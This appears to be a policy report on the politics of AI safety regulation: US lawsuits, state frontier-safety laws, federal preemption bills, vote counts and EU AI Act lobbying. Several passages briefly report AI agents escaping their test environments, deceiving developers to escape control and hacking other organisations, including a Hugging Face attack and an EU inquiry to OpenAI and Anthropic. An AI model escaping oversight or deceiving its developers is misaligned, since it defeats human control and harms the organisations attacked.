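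Four days earlier, four nonprofits had sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business, asking a judge to stop them from developing or deploying new models. The plaintiffs include Public Citizen, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Heat Initiative, which campaigns for children's online safety. Matthew Platkin, a former attorney general of New Jersey, filed the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), the suit treats the development of superintelligence as unlawful, along with "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help build better ones.

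California lets private plaintiffs use its unfair competition law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threat (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Even if a judge accepts that as a loss, the judge is much more likely to order one company to improve its monitoring than to order five companies to freeze new models.

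The nonprofits' suit again united consumer, child-safety and AI-safety groups around stopping something, without requiring them to agree on what should replace it. But the groups are also suing Anthropic, which helps fund the nonprofit behind Public First. A company facing a demand to halt all its work may become less willing to help pass a milder rule.

### Extinction or nearer harms?

Safety advocates disagree about what to tell the public. Some lead with human extinction because it worries them most. Others prefer to start with harms people already recognise, such as chatbots that hurt children, and raise the larger risks later.

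In a preregistered trial published in March 2026, the Social Change Lab, a British research group, randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms from AI and then measured how willing they were to act. On its index, environmental harms scored 100, job losses 58, damage to relationships 38 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. More than a quarter of the participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action. People were also more willing to act on harms that were close in time or threatened others they cared about.

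Extinction does badly on each of these counts. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to Ortutay and Sanders, mentioned the film *The Terminator* and said, "I really don’t have anything I can do to control it." Americans are still concerned about control of AI. In the same poll, about 8 in 10 called it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, roughly as many as wanted it to protect workers.

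Critics of the extinction message also worry that it draws attention away from harms AI is already causing. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in survey experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Reading about existential risk made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Safety advocates can therefore raise both subjects, at least with the public. The experiments did not test whether lawmakers, whose time is limited, neglect one subject when they take up the other.

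The Social Change Lab's results are a good guide to what gets people to sign a petition, but less useful for deciding what to campaign for, because a campaign that starts with nearer harms risks winning rules only for those harms. The trial covered ordinary adults in one country, and politicians may respond differently. ControlAI, a campaign group that stresses the risk of extinction, used a team of three to persuade more than a hundred British parliamentarians to back AI safety measures.

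Safety advocates could use different messages for different audiences, emphasizing nearer harms with the public and catastrophic risk with legislators and officials. But both messages have to support the same bill. Requirements for incident reporting and independent testing may be the best way to connect them, because they could cover both a chatbot that encourages a teenager to hurt themselves and an agent that breaks out of its test environment.

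### If AI becomes a partisan issue

Until at least January 2029, a federal safety law will need Republican votes to overcome a Senate filibuster or a veto by President Trump. If Republican voters come to see AI safety as a Democratic cause, the Democrats' majorities will not be enough to pass one.

The parties already differ somewhat. In the September poll, about three-quarters of Democrats said AI was developing too fast, compared with only about half of Republicans. But neither party is widely seen as better on the issue yet. About 4 in 10 Americans trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of each party's supporters thought their own was better.

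Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, examined how a new issue turns partisan. They surveyed 129 state legislators in late 2021 and early 2022, and studied how Idaho, Colorado and Illinois passed laws on AI. Both parties then broadly supported regulation. The survey is thin evidence, since the researchers had invited 7,355 legislators, but the laws themselves show that the parties could cooperate. Four choices can bring out party loyalties:

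- how people define the problem;
- which policy tools they propose;
- who speaks for the bill;
- which established area of policy they attach it to.

Jacobson and her co-authors call a sponsor's attempt to place a bill in a friendly policy area "subsystem shopping". For example, a sponsor might present an AI bill as insurance regulation to keep it away from arguments about policing and race. By their account, cooperation became harder as AI became tied to subjects associated with one party, as lobbying became better organised, and as legislators moved from studying AI to regulating it firmly. Safety advocates are now asking for firm rules, so they should expect more partisan resistance than the early laws met.

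Opponents can also deliberately make an issue partisan. After losing the 2025 fight over a moratorium on state AI laws, Cruz blamed China, the Democratic governor of California, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups" that wanted to "mandate woke AI". PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* points out that he left out the many Republican state officials who had opposed him. The Democrats' advertisements against House Republicans who voted for the moratorium can scare other Republicans out of siding with the industry, but they can also persuade them that Democrats are using AI safety as a weapon against them.

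Safety advocates have tried to keep allies in both parties. Their donors support candidates of both, according to International Business Times' *AI Safety Advocates Are Spending Tens of Millions* (2026), and the Kill Switch Act has a sponsor from each. Republicans such as Blackburn sided with them in 2025 to protect children, performers and state powers, so advocates may be tempted to present a frontier safety bill as serving one of those causes. That could win Republican votes, but senators who supported the bill to protect children would have little reason to defend its tests for frontier models when companies tried to remove them.

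## Which safety rules have passed, and which could pass next?

California, New York and Illinois have passed safety laws for frontier developers, and Congress has passed none. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) finds that the three laws share much the same core requirements. Developers must be open about their models, write down how they manage severe risks and report serious incidents. Illinois also requires outside audits. No American legislature has yet required developers to get permission before releasing a model, or limited how capable a model may be.

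| Measure | What it required | Who would pay | For and against | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, California, 2024 | Safety plans, audits and a shutdown ability for the costliest models | Their developers | For: safety advocates, and Anthropic with reservations. Against: OpenAI, Meta, start-up investors | Vetoed |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Published safety plans, incident reports, protection for whistleblowers | Mostly developers with revenue above $500 million | For: safety advocates, Anthropic. Against: some trade groups and investors | Signed September 2025 |
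| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Large developers | For: safety advocates. Against: Leading the Future | Signed December 2025 |
| Federal preemption order, December 2025 | Lawsuits against state AI laws, and less broadband money for states that keep them | States | For: the technology industry. Against: Democrats, some populist Republicans | Stalled in the courts by June 2026 |
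| Obernolte-Trahan draft, June 2026 | Regular audits and incident reports, with a three-year override of state laws on developing models | Large developers, and states | For: six House members, three from each party. Against: safety groups, unions, parts of industry | Rewritten in July as the FRONTIER Act, still in committee |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Internal safety teams, outside auditors and board oversight, all voluntary | Companies that signed | For: the President and the signatories. It needed no vote | Teams and auditors due by 31 December 2026, standards by 31 January 2027 |

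None of the measures that became law faced united opposition from the leading AI companies.

### What changed between SB 1047 and SB 53

Scott Wiener, a California state senator, wrote both SB 1047 and SB 53. SB 1047 applied to models that cost more than $100 million to train, and it gave the state several ways to stop or punish a release. SB 53 kept the documentation requirements and dropped most of the other provisions.

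| | SB 1047, as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Release of a model | Barred if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm | No bar |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | None |
| Report of a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, and 30% for later violations | $1 million per violation |

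For a model that took $1 billion of computing power to train, SB 1047 would have allowed a first fine of up to $100 million, a hundred times the maximum under SB 53.

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, objecting that it singled out models by size and cost regardless of how they were used. He then asked a group of academics to propose a better framework. Its leaders included the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, who had publicly opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group recommended more openness, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, and Wiener amended SB 53 to match. Project Liberty's *The AI safety law that Big Tech supported* (2025) describes a year's work to bring policymakers, technology leaders and safety advocates together.

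OpenAI and Meta, which had fought SB 1047, welcomed SB 53 after Newsom signed it. Some trade groups still opposed it, and Andreessen Horowitz still objected to states taking the lead. The larger companies had little reason to keep fighting, because most of them had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and SB 53 mainly required them to do so.

The debate had also become less tribal. On a Lawfare podcast about the veto, the law professor Kevin Frazier called SB 1047 a "litmus test" for belonging to the AI safety community, and few politicians want to vote on a test like that. By 2025, a legislator could support SB 53 as the recommendation of the governor's own experts.

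SB 53 requires little that the leading companies were not already doing, so it does not refute the forecast that AI companies will defeat strict rules. But it lets the state fine a company that breaks its own published plan, which a voluntary promise could not. It also gave other states a law to copy and extend. New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, fines them up to $3 million for repeat violations, and requires large developers to keep their ownership details on file with the state, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Illinois's SB 315 comes closest to a strict rule because it requires developers to pay an outside auditor and give the auditor access.

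Each later law in such a series adds less cost than it would have alone. Suppose complying with SB 53 costs a company $5 million a year. Complying with a stricter law elsewhere would cost $8 million, but $5 million of that would pay for work SB 53 already requires, so defeating the second law would save the company only $3 million. SB 1047 would have imposed all its requirements at once, so companies could save the full cost by defeating it.

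### Washington tries to override the states

After the Senate stripped a moratorium on state AI laws from the 2025 tax bill, House leaders tried to put preemption into the annual defence bill. House members strongly opposed this in a letter of 26 November 2025 to the leaders of both chambers (Office of Rep. Doris Matsui, 2025). Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, gave up in December, saying the defence bill was not the "best place" for it. Transformer's *Another preemption defeat shows the AI industry is fighting a losing battle* argued that the second loss might hurt the industry more than the first.

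President Trump then acted alone, issuing an executive order on 11 December 2025. An executive order cannot cancel a state law, so this one relied on pressure. According to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*, the Justice Department was to challenge state AI laws that conflicted with federal policy, and states with "onerous" laws could lose some of their remaining broadband money. The money came from a $42.5 billion programme, much of it meant for rural areas, which may be one reason some Trump supporters joined Democrats in opposing the order. By June 2026 the effort had stalled in the courts, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

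New York's governor signed the RAISE Act within days of the order, and Illinois passed its law the next year, so the threat did not stop either state. It may have deterred others, though that would be hard to see from outside.

### Audits in exchange for preemption

In June 2026 two House members, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It offered defenders of state regulation federal safety rules in exchange for a three-year ban on states regulating the development of AI models specifically. Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks and hire a licensed "independent verification organisation" within a year, and again every six months. The auditors would have seen unredacted records and judged whether the company's precautions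 were adequate.

The draft drew opposition from industry, civil society and labour, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brad Carson called preemption a "generational mistake", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). His group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had already run advertisements in Massachusetts against Trahan's position. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, called the draft the best federal attempt so far but said Congress should not pass it as written, and recommended a narrower override and stronger federal powers.

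The word "development" caused much of the trouble. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that many state laws do not separate developing a model from using it. A law on chatbots for children might survive, but perhaps not if it changed how a company trained the chatbot. The draft would also have ended a California law that requires developers of every size to summarise their training data, according to a question-and-answer sheet from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026). That would have helped small developers but hurt writers and artists trying to find out whether a company had used their work.

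Seven weeks later the sponsors introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office shows how much had changed.

- **Coverage.** Spending on AI now counts as well as revenue. A "large" developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. For a "very large" one the figures are $5 billion and $10 billion.
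- **Audits.** Large developers undergo a yearly audit of whether they comply. Very large ones must also retain a licensed verifier, which can look at their records at any time.
- **Emergency orders.** The Secretary of Commerce can suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk.
- **Preemption.** States could not impose their own duties on transparency about catastrophic risk, on auditing or on incident reports. They would keep their laws on children, general consumer protection and the use of AI.

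The July bill covers a start-up that has spent $2 billion on AI but sells only $100 million a year, though the June audits would not have applied to it. A company with sales of $600 million that has spent only $300 million on AI would have faced the June audits but is not covered by the July bill. The new thresholds therefore reach serious competitors sooner and spare many of the medium-sized firms that a revenue threshold affects most.

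The July bill also dropped a good deal of the June draft, including a requirement that employers give 60 days' notice when AI was a substantial factor in a mass layoff. *Congress moves at tech pace* suggests that such sections were there to win votes. Without them, the bill is easier to understand but gives unions nothing.

The narrower override won over at least one opponent, the consumer group Public Knowledge. It had opposed the June draft but endorsed the July bill as the best proposal so far, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *ICYMI*. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *What They’re Saying* collects praise from people who seldom agree. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called it "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced", and Samuel Hammond of the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation liked its light-touch approach. Trahan's staff chose the quotations,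 and even these admirers listed flaws. Carson's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, objects in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* that the bill still overrides state safeguards and gives whistleblowers nowhere to report violations.

The June override would have expired after three years, but the sponsors' summary of the July bill gives no end date for its override. A state that accepted the narrower July version might be giving up its power over frontier safety permanently.

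### A pledge in place of a law

On 29 September 2026 the White House announced an accord with the leading AI companies. Franzen, citing *Semafor*, reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg started the discussions and circulated wording that ended up in the text. The accord relies on safeguards that the companies run themselves, with external audits and board oversight. It creates no regulator but leaves room for later legislation.

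The administration has since set deadlines. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

An industry that writes its own rules can use them to argue that a law is unnecessary, and Zuckerberg's role makes it reasonable to suspect that here. But the accord also weakens the industry's best argument against audits, their cost. If an audit costs $20 million a year, a law requiring one would have added $20 million to a company's annual costs before the accord. Once the company has hired an auditor under the accord, the same law adds only the cost of whatever it requires beyond the accord.

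If the January standards are detailed, Congress can copy them, much as SB 53 copied the Seoul promises. If they let each company define an adequate audit, Congress would still have to write most of the rules itself. The auditors would also lack the independence that the FRONTIER Act is meant to secure through licences, a ban on misleading reports, and yearly checks by Congress's investigators. Either this president or a later one could drop the accord without anyone's approval.

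### Which kinds of rule can pass

The record so far suggests an order, from the rules that pass most easily to those that nobody has passed.

| Type of rule | Who pays | Organised group that gains | American record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers, a little | Companies that already publish | Law in three states |
| Incident reports | Developers that have accidents | State attorneys general, security firms, companies that AI agents attack | Law in three states |
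| Audits | Large developers | Auditing firms | Law in Illinois, pledged in the accord, in the main House bill |
| Emergency orders against one model | The developer concerned | Its competitors | In House bills |
| Licensing before release | Every frontier developer, newcomers most | Established developers, in theory | Proposed, never passed |
| Limits on capability | The leading developers | Developers that are behind | Discussed by companies |
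| A general pause | Every frontier developer, their customers and investors | Hardly anyone with money | Demanded in one lawsuit |

Delay costs a company far more than testing and paperwork. Suppose a company expects a new model to bring in $10 billion a year. A rule that holds the model back for three months costs about $2.5 billion, which is 125 times the $20 million a year for testing and paperwork in the earlier example. The company therefore has much more reason to fight the delay.

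**Disclosure** has no passionate supporters outside the safety movement, but it hardly needs them because its opponents lose little. Its weakness is that a company can comply by publishing a poor plan. The FRONTIER Act would let a new Under Secretary of Commerce set minimum requirements for the plans. Those requirements would start to burden companies, and companies would concentrate their lobbying there.

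**Incident reports** are riskier for companies than they seem, because a report can become evidence in court. California's suit against OpenAI relies partly on incidents that the company had not made public. Companies therefore argue about what counts as an incident. State laws include cases where a model deceives its developer to escape control. The June draft left out such cases, and the July bill restored them for deception outside a designed test. The Hugging Face attack would probably count under the July bill as a loss of control, regardless of the agents' intent. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, finds broad agreement between governments on frontier rules but warns that disputes over definitions and scope have often blocked legislation.

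A law that requires **audits** creates a lobby that wants to keep them. In Yandle's terms, the auditors are bootleggers, who profit from a rule that safety advocates support on principle. If six developers each paid $20 million a year for audits and ten firms split the work equally, each firm would receive $12 million. That is a small sum for OpenAI but a large one for a young auditing firm, which could easily afford a lobbyist. The groups praising the FRONTIER Act already include Fathom, which promotes a market in independent verifiers, and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI).

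Auditors who depend on developers for fees may go easy on them, as credit-rating agencies did with banks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that the government should do the audits itself at first, since a private market does not yet exist, and should approve any private firm that takes over. This would be safer but would probably have fewer supporters, because it needs public money and staff and gives auditing firms no business until later.

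**Emergency orders** are much easier to accept than pauses, though they look similar. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue a provisional order lasting up to 45 days, normally after giving the company notice and a chance to fix the problem. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and extending it would require a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day.

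A company that sees a 2 per cent chance each year of a three-month order expects to lose

0.02 × $2.5 billion = $50 million

a year, compared with $2.5 billion for a general pause of the same length. It also gets some protection in return. The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. That is worth something under an administration that has already fought Anthropic in court over its standing as a defence supplier, though the clause wouldn't cover that dispute. The AI Kill Switch Act would create a similar power, and its shutdown requirement revives part of SB 1047.

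**Licensing** had Sam Altman's support in 2023 but lost it within two years. The closest proposal in Congress is a 2025 bill from Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, which would bar developers from releasing an advanced model unless they had taken part in federal testing. If established companies expected licences to protect them, they would be lobbying for this bill. The FRONTIER Act requires licences only for auditors.

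**Limits on capability** divide even the companies that want them, because the choice of measure decides which companies are held back. Companies that are behind would gain from a limit while they catch up, but would then face it themselves. A **general pause** is politically the hardest to pass. Safety advocates can explain why everyone might be better off, but no industry has a business interest in funding the campaign.

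The order depends partly on timing. Audit requirements failed in California in 2024 but became law in Illinois two years later. An accident worse than the Hugging Face attack could move licensing up the list, as the thalidomide disaster led Congress to tighten the approval of new medicines in 1962. Without such an accident, each rule seems to become possible once companies have started doing what it requires. That process is slow, and no company will pause for long on its own.

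### A rival bill that keeps state laws

In November three House members, Democrats Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia and Republican Celeste Maloy of Utah, published an outline of the SAFE AI Act. It resembles the FRONTIER Act in most respects, with safety frameworks, incident reports, outside checks, civil penalties and an emergency power to stop dangerous models. But states could go further, since Jacobs calls it "a floor – not a ceiling", according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). Maloy stressed that it leaves room for Utah to set its own safeguards. The sponsors were still asking for comments and had not yet introduced a bill.

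A federal floor suits the states and most safety groups but still leaves companies with several sets of rules. Arnold and Amdur (2026) give a different reason not to rely on states in *Voters Want Congress to Act on AI. Here's the Mistake to Avoid*. They argue that AI is central to national security and foreign relations, which are matters for Congress. That is a good reason for a strong federal law, but a weaker reason to stop California from requiring an extra audit, since the audit would not interfere with foreign policy.

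The two camps have worked together. Trahan and Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders in September, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026). The leaders did not bring a frontier safety bill to a vote. By late that month, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, as News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’: Congress struggles with policies rippling from AI development* (2026) reported.

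### The votes in the new Congress

The Congress elected in November 2026 first sits in January 2027. Bills still pending in the previous Congress will expire, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Republicans held 53 Senate seats before the 2026 election, so a preemption bill would have needed seven Democrats to end debate, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*. Democrats then took seven Republican seats, in Iowa, Kansas, Maine, North Carolina, Ohio, South Carolina and Texas. If they lost none of their own, they and the independents who caucus with them will have 54. Democrats won 215 of 435 House seats in 2024, and the Associated Press reported the morning after the 2026 vote that more than two dozen districts had flipped. A net gain of 25 would give them 240, and late results may have added a few.

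| Step | Votes needed | Democrats | Republicans needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | about 240 | none |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 54 | 6 |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 54 | 13 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | about 240 | about 50 |

The figures assume that every member votes and that Democrats stay together. Winning over six Republican senators is realistic, since fifteen Democrats crossed over on the permitting act and Hawley already backs mandatory testing. Overriding a veto would be harder, because it would take more than a quarter of the Republicans in each chamber, and only five House Republicans have signed on to the FRONTIER Act, the SAFE AI Act or the Kill Switch Act. Congress overrode one of the ten vetoes Trump issued in his first term, on the annual defence bill.

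Democrats will not all stay together if a bill overrides state laws. Let d be the number of Democratic senators who refuse to support it. Supporters then need

6 + d

A bill needs 6 Republican votes to end debate if every Democrat supports it, and 14 if eight Democrats refuse. A floor like the SAFE AI Act's loses almost no Democrats, but it offers Republicans and the President less, so sponsors have to decide which party's votes are easier to win.

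It has also become much harder for companies to win preemption without safety rules. With 46 seats, Republicans would need 14 Democrats to end debate, twice as many as before. In 2025 they avoided the 60-vote threshold by using a budget bill, which needs only a simple majority. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, expected later attempts to fall outside that procedure and so need 60 votes. From January, Democrats also decide what goes into a budget bill.

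### What a veto threat would do

In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Juan Londoño (2026) of the libertarian Cato Institute argues that the President's veto will moderate the new majority. Members want heavy-handed rules, he writes, but a bill has to survive an administration that prefers a light touch, so Congress will have to settle for rules that deal with the main concerns without burdening innovation. The vote counts support him on the strictest proposals. A licensing bill that Trump opposed would need the votes of 13 Republican senators and about 50 Republicans in the House, and there is no sign of that much support.

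The President's argument is weaker against audits and incident reports. Six companies have promised him they will hire outside auditors, so he would have trouble explaining why a law requiring auditors is intolerable. He also wants preemption, which Democrats can block in the Senate just as he can veto their bills.

Both sides therefore have a reason to accept something close to the FRONTIER Act, in which the federal government takes over a narrow subject and regulates it properly. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat, called the bill imperfect but said Congress needed one "that can actually pass this Congress and get signed into law" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). This Congress will not pass it, but the same reasoning applies to the next one. The deal could still fail if Trump demanded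 a wider override of state law, or if Democrats decided to keep the issue for the 2028 campaign.

Hopes for a law in early 2027 rest on the calendar as much as on the votes. Leicht, in *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, argued before the elections that advocates should prepare to get a law through right after them, before the next primaries. Members are then furthest from facing voters and super PACs. Smith and colleagues (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, also think a federal standard is possible, though they expect the patchwork of state laws to survive. The House could pass a bill by spring, because the text is already written and Democrats can pass it alone, but the Senate has to find six Republican votes and the White House has to decide what it wants. A signed law therefore looks more plausible later in 2027 than in the first few months, and no law at all remains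 a serious possibility.

Even if Congress passed a law quickly, its requirements would not apply right away. The FRONTIER Act gives the Under Secretary 180 days to write the minimum requirements for safety frameworks and the rules for licensing verifiers. If the President signed such a bill on 1 June 2027, those rules would be due on 28 November, and the first licensed verifiers would be unlikely to start before 2028. AVERI, which otherwise supports the bill, wants state laws to stay in force until their federal replacements are ready. Without that, a developer could spend six months or more with California's requirements gone and the federal ones still in draft.

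## Do the same coalitions form in Europe, Britain and China?

In the United States, a federal safety law needs the support of the House, 60 senators and usually the President, and the companies it would cover are mostly American. The European Union, Britain and China each differ on at least one of these points. Companies have won softer rules in the EU and China, and Britain has no general AI law. But the companies' most useful allies were national governments in the EU and, probably, economic ministries in China.

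### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The AI Act, which the European Commission proposed in 2021, sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few, sets conditions for "high-risk" ones such as software that screens job applicants, and leaves most alone. ChatGPT, released in late 2022, did not fit this scheme because people can use it for almost anything. In March 2023 the two members of the European Parliament (MEPs) leading its work on the Act proposed treating such systems as high-risk.

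MEPs registered 67 meetings on AI that month, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023). The group campaigns against corporate influence in Brussels, but its figures come from meetings that politicians and officials declared. In 2023, up to the autumn, MEPs declared 277 meetings on AI, of which 185 were with companies or trade associations and about one in ten with civil society groups. Senior Commission officials declared 97, of which 84 were with industry, 12 with civil society and one with academics. Corporate Europe Observatory (2024) later put industry's share of the Commission's AI meetings in 2023 at 78 per cent instead of 87.

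In June 2023 Parliament voted for lighter duties on "foundation models", the general-purpose models that other companies build products on. Lobbying probably helped, though some conservative MEPs had objected from the start that the first proposal would cover harmless uses. The companies then turned to national governments. Microsoft wanted to delete references to independent experts and exempt models that were not on the market. Meta sent governments a 134-page document with its own wording for dozens of articles. The American government suggested that outside experts need only be "sufficiently" independent.

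Most of this resembles the politics in Washington, but the role of Mistral AI does not. The French start-up launched in May 2023 and raised €105 million. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was one of its founding advisers and helped organise an open letter in which 150 European companies objected to the rules. Late that year France, Germany and Italy called for "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct" instead. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholars, attributes their position to pressure from Mistral and the German developer Aleph Alpha.

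In the Council of the EU, where national governments vote, a law needs the support of 55 per cent of member states with 65 per cent of the population. Opponents can block it with more than 35 per cent of the population, provided that they include at least four states. Germany has about 84 million people, France 68 million and Italy 59 million, out of 448 million:

(84 + 68 + 59) / 448 ≈ 0.47

The three governments therefore needed only one more state, of any size, to stop the Act. Mistral was about six months old and had little money compared with American technology firms, but it had the support of a government that hoped for a European rival to ChatGPT.

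Corporate Europe Observatory says that lobbying by the two start-ups "tipped the scales". This is hard to check because the American companies wanted much the same thing and the two lobbying efforts overlapped. Mistral was negotiating a partnership with Microsoft while it lobbied, according to MLex's *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act*.

Negotiators settled the Act in December 2023 after about 36 hours of talks. They kept binding duties, which the three governments had opposed, but left most of the detail to a code of practice. The heaviest duties apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations. Developers must test these models, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. These duties are the EU's closest equivalent to the American state laws on frontier safety, and the EU agreed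 on them almost two years before California passed SB 53.

### The code of practice

Thirteen scientists led the drafting of the code, and more than 1,000 parties asked to take part, according to Tech Policy Press. The Commission's new AI Office admitted nearly 400 organisations, but not on equal terms. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* reports that model developers had their own workshops with the scientists. Fifteen American companies made up nearly half of the invited developers. The other roughly 350 organisations had to submit questions in advance through an app, and civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft.

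The second draft divided risks into a mandatory list, which included nuclear risks and loss of human oversight, and an optional one. Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for large-scale illegal discrimination to move to the optional list, and the third draft moved it. The third draft also weakened the copyright rules by requiring developers only to make "reasonable efforts" to get information about the copyright status of data sets they obtained from others, instead of checking it.

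The final code of July 2025 kept it mandatory to address severe risks, which are weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. A person at a non-profit who followed the talks told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation, but far less than it resisted the copyright rules. That makes sense, because copyright claims could cost developers a great deal, while the safety rules, like California's, were close to what the leading companies were already doing. Groups concerned with discrimination and authors' rights did worse than safety advocates.

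Developers had bargaining power while the scientists were writing the code, because signing is voluntary and the work would have been wasted if none of them had signed. A company that refuses to sign must still obey the Act and find its own way to show that it does. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* reports that Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI said they would follow the code and that Meta declined. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

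### Who wanted to delay the Act

Technology companies' declared spending on lobbying in Brussels rose from €97 million a year in 2021 to €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025. Ten companies and associations spent €49 million of the 2025 total, and Meta spent the most, €10 million (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims*). In the first half of 2025, the largest firms had 146 meetings with the Commission and 232 with MEPs (Marinescu, 2025, *Big Tech has allocated 151 million euros to undermine EU legislation*). They lobbied on AI more than any other subject, according to MLex's *Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high* (2025).

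Many of them wanted more time. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl's *How Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back of digital rights* (2026) quotes requests from two trade associations, CCIA and DigitalEurope, for a delay of at least 12 months after guidance or technical standards were ready. Meta wanted to pause the whole Act. The Trump administration supported a delay, and in 2025 it complained to the Commission that the code of practice was too burdensome. At the end of October 2025 the Commission was still denying that it planned a pause, but on 19 November it proposed delaying the high-risk rules as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. It had held five workshops to help prepare the package. Their 138 participants included 114 from companies and 9 from civil society, according to LobbyControl's *The EU's 2026 Corporate Lobby League* (2026).

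Civil society groups, several think tanks and the Social Democrats in Parliament opposed the package. The far right supported it, which fits the study of 33 parliaments, where most radical-right speakers presented AI as an opportunity. Meta met far-right MEPs once in the previous parliamentary term and 38 times in the current one by January 2026. Since the 2024 election, conservatives have been able to form a majority with parties to their right, so companies no longer need the Social Democrats' support (von Eynern and Schnock, in *KI-Lobbying im transatlantischen Vergleich*).

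The matching demands do not prove that lobbying caused the delay. In 2024 Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, had already singled out the Act in a report on the EU's weak competitiveness. The companies' complaint was also reasonable, because firms struggle to comply with a rule before the technical standards that explain it exist. The deadline helped the companies too, because the high-risk rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026 and MEPs who disliked the package had little time to rewrite it.

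The law firm Cuatrecasas reports that the EU published the final regulation on 24 July 2026. It took effect three days later.

| Part of the Act | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | From 2 August 2026 | From 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems built into products | From 2 August 2027 | From 2 August 2028 |
| Public register of systems that companies judge not to be high-risk | Required | Still required, though the Commission proposed to drop it |
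| Banned practices | Eight | Ten |
| Fines for developers of general-purpose models | From 2 August 2026 | No change |

The trade association Leaseurope reported the new dates. The changes also give the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

Meta therefore got much less than the pause it wanted. The delay covers rules that would have burdened employers, banks and manufacturers across Europe. The duties on general-purpose models, which fall mostly on a few American companies, stayed on schedule.

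### The Commission's first test

Since August the Commission has been able to investigate developers of general-purpose models and fine them up to 3 per cent of yearly sales. A company with sales of €40 billion could face a fine of

0.03 × €40 billion = €1.2 billion

which is more than a thousand times the $1 million that SB 53 allows for each violation.

In October the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information about the AI agents that had escaped from their tests and hacked other organisations. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that formal investigations could open that month or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

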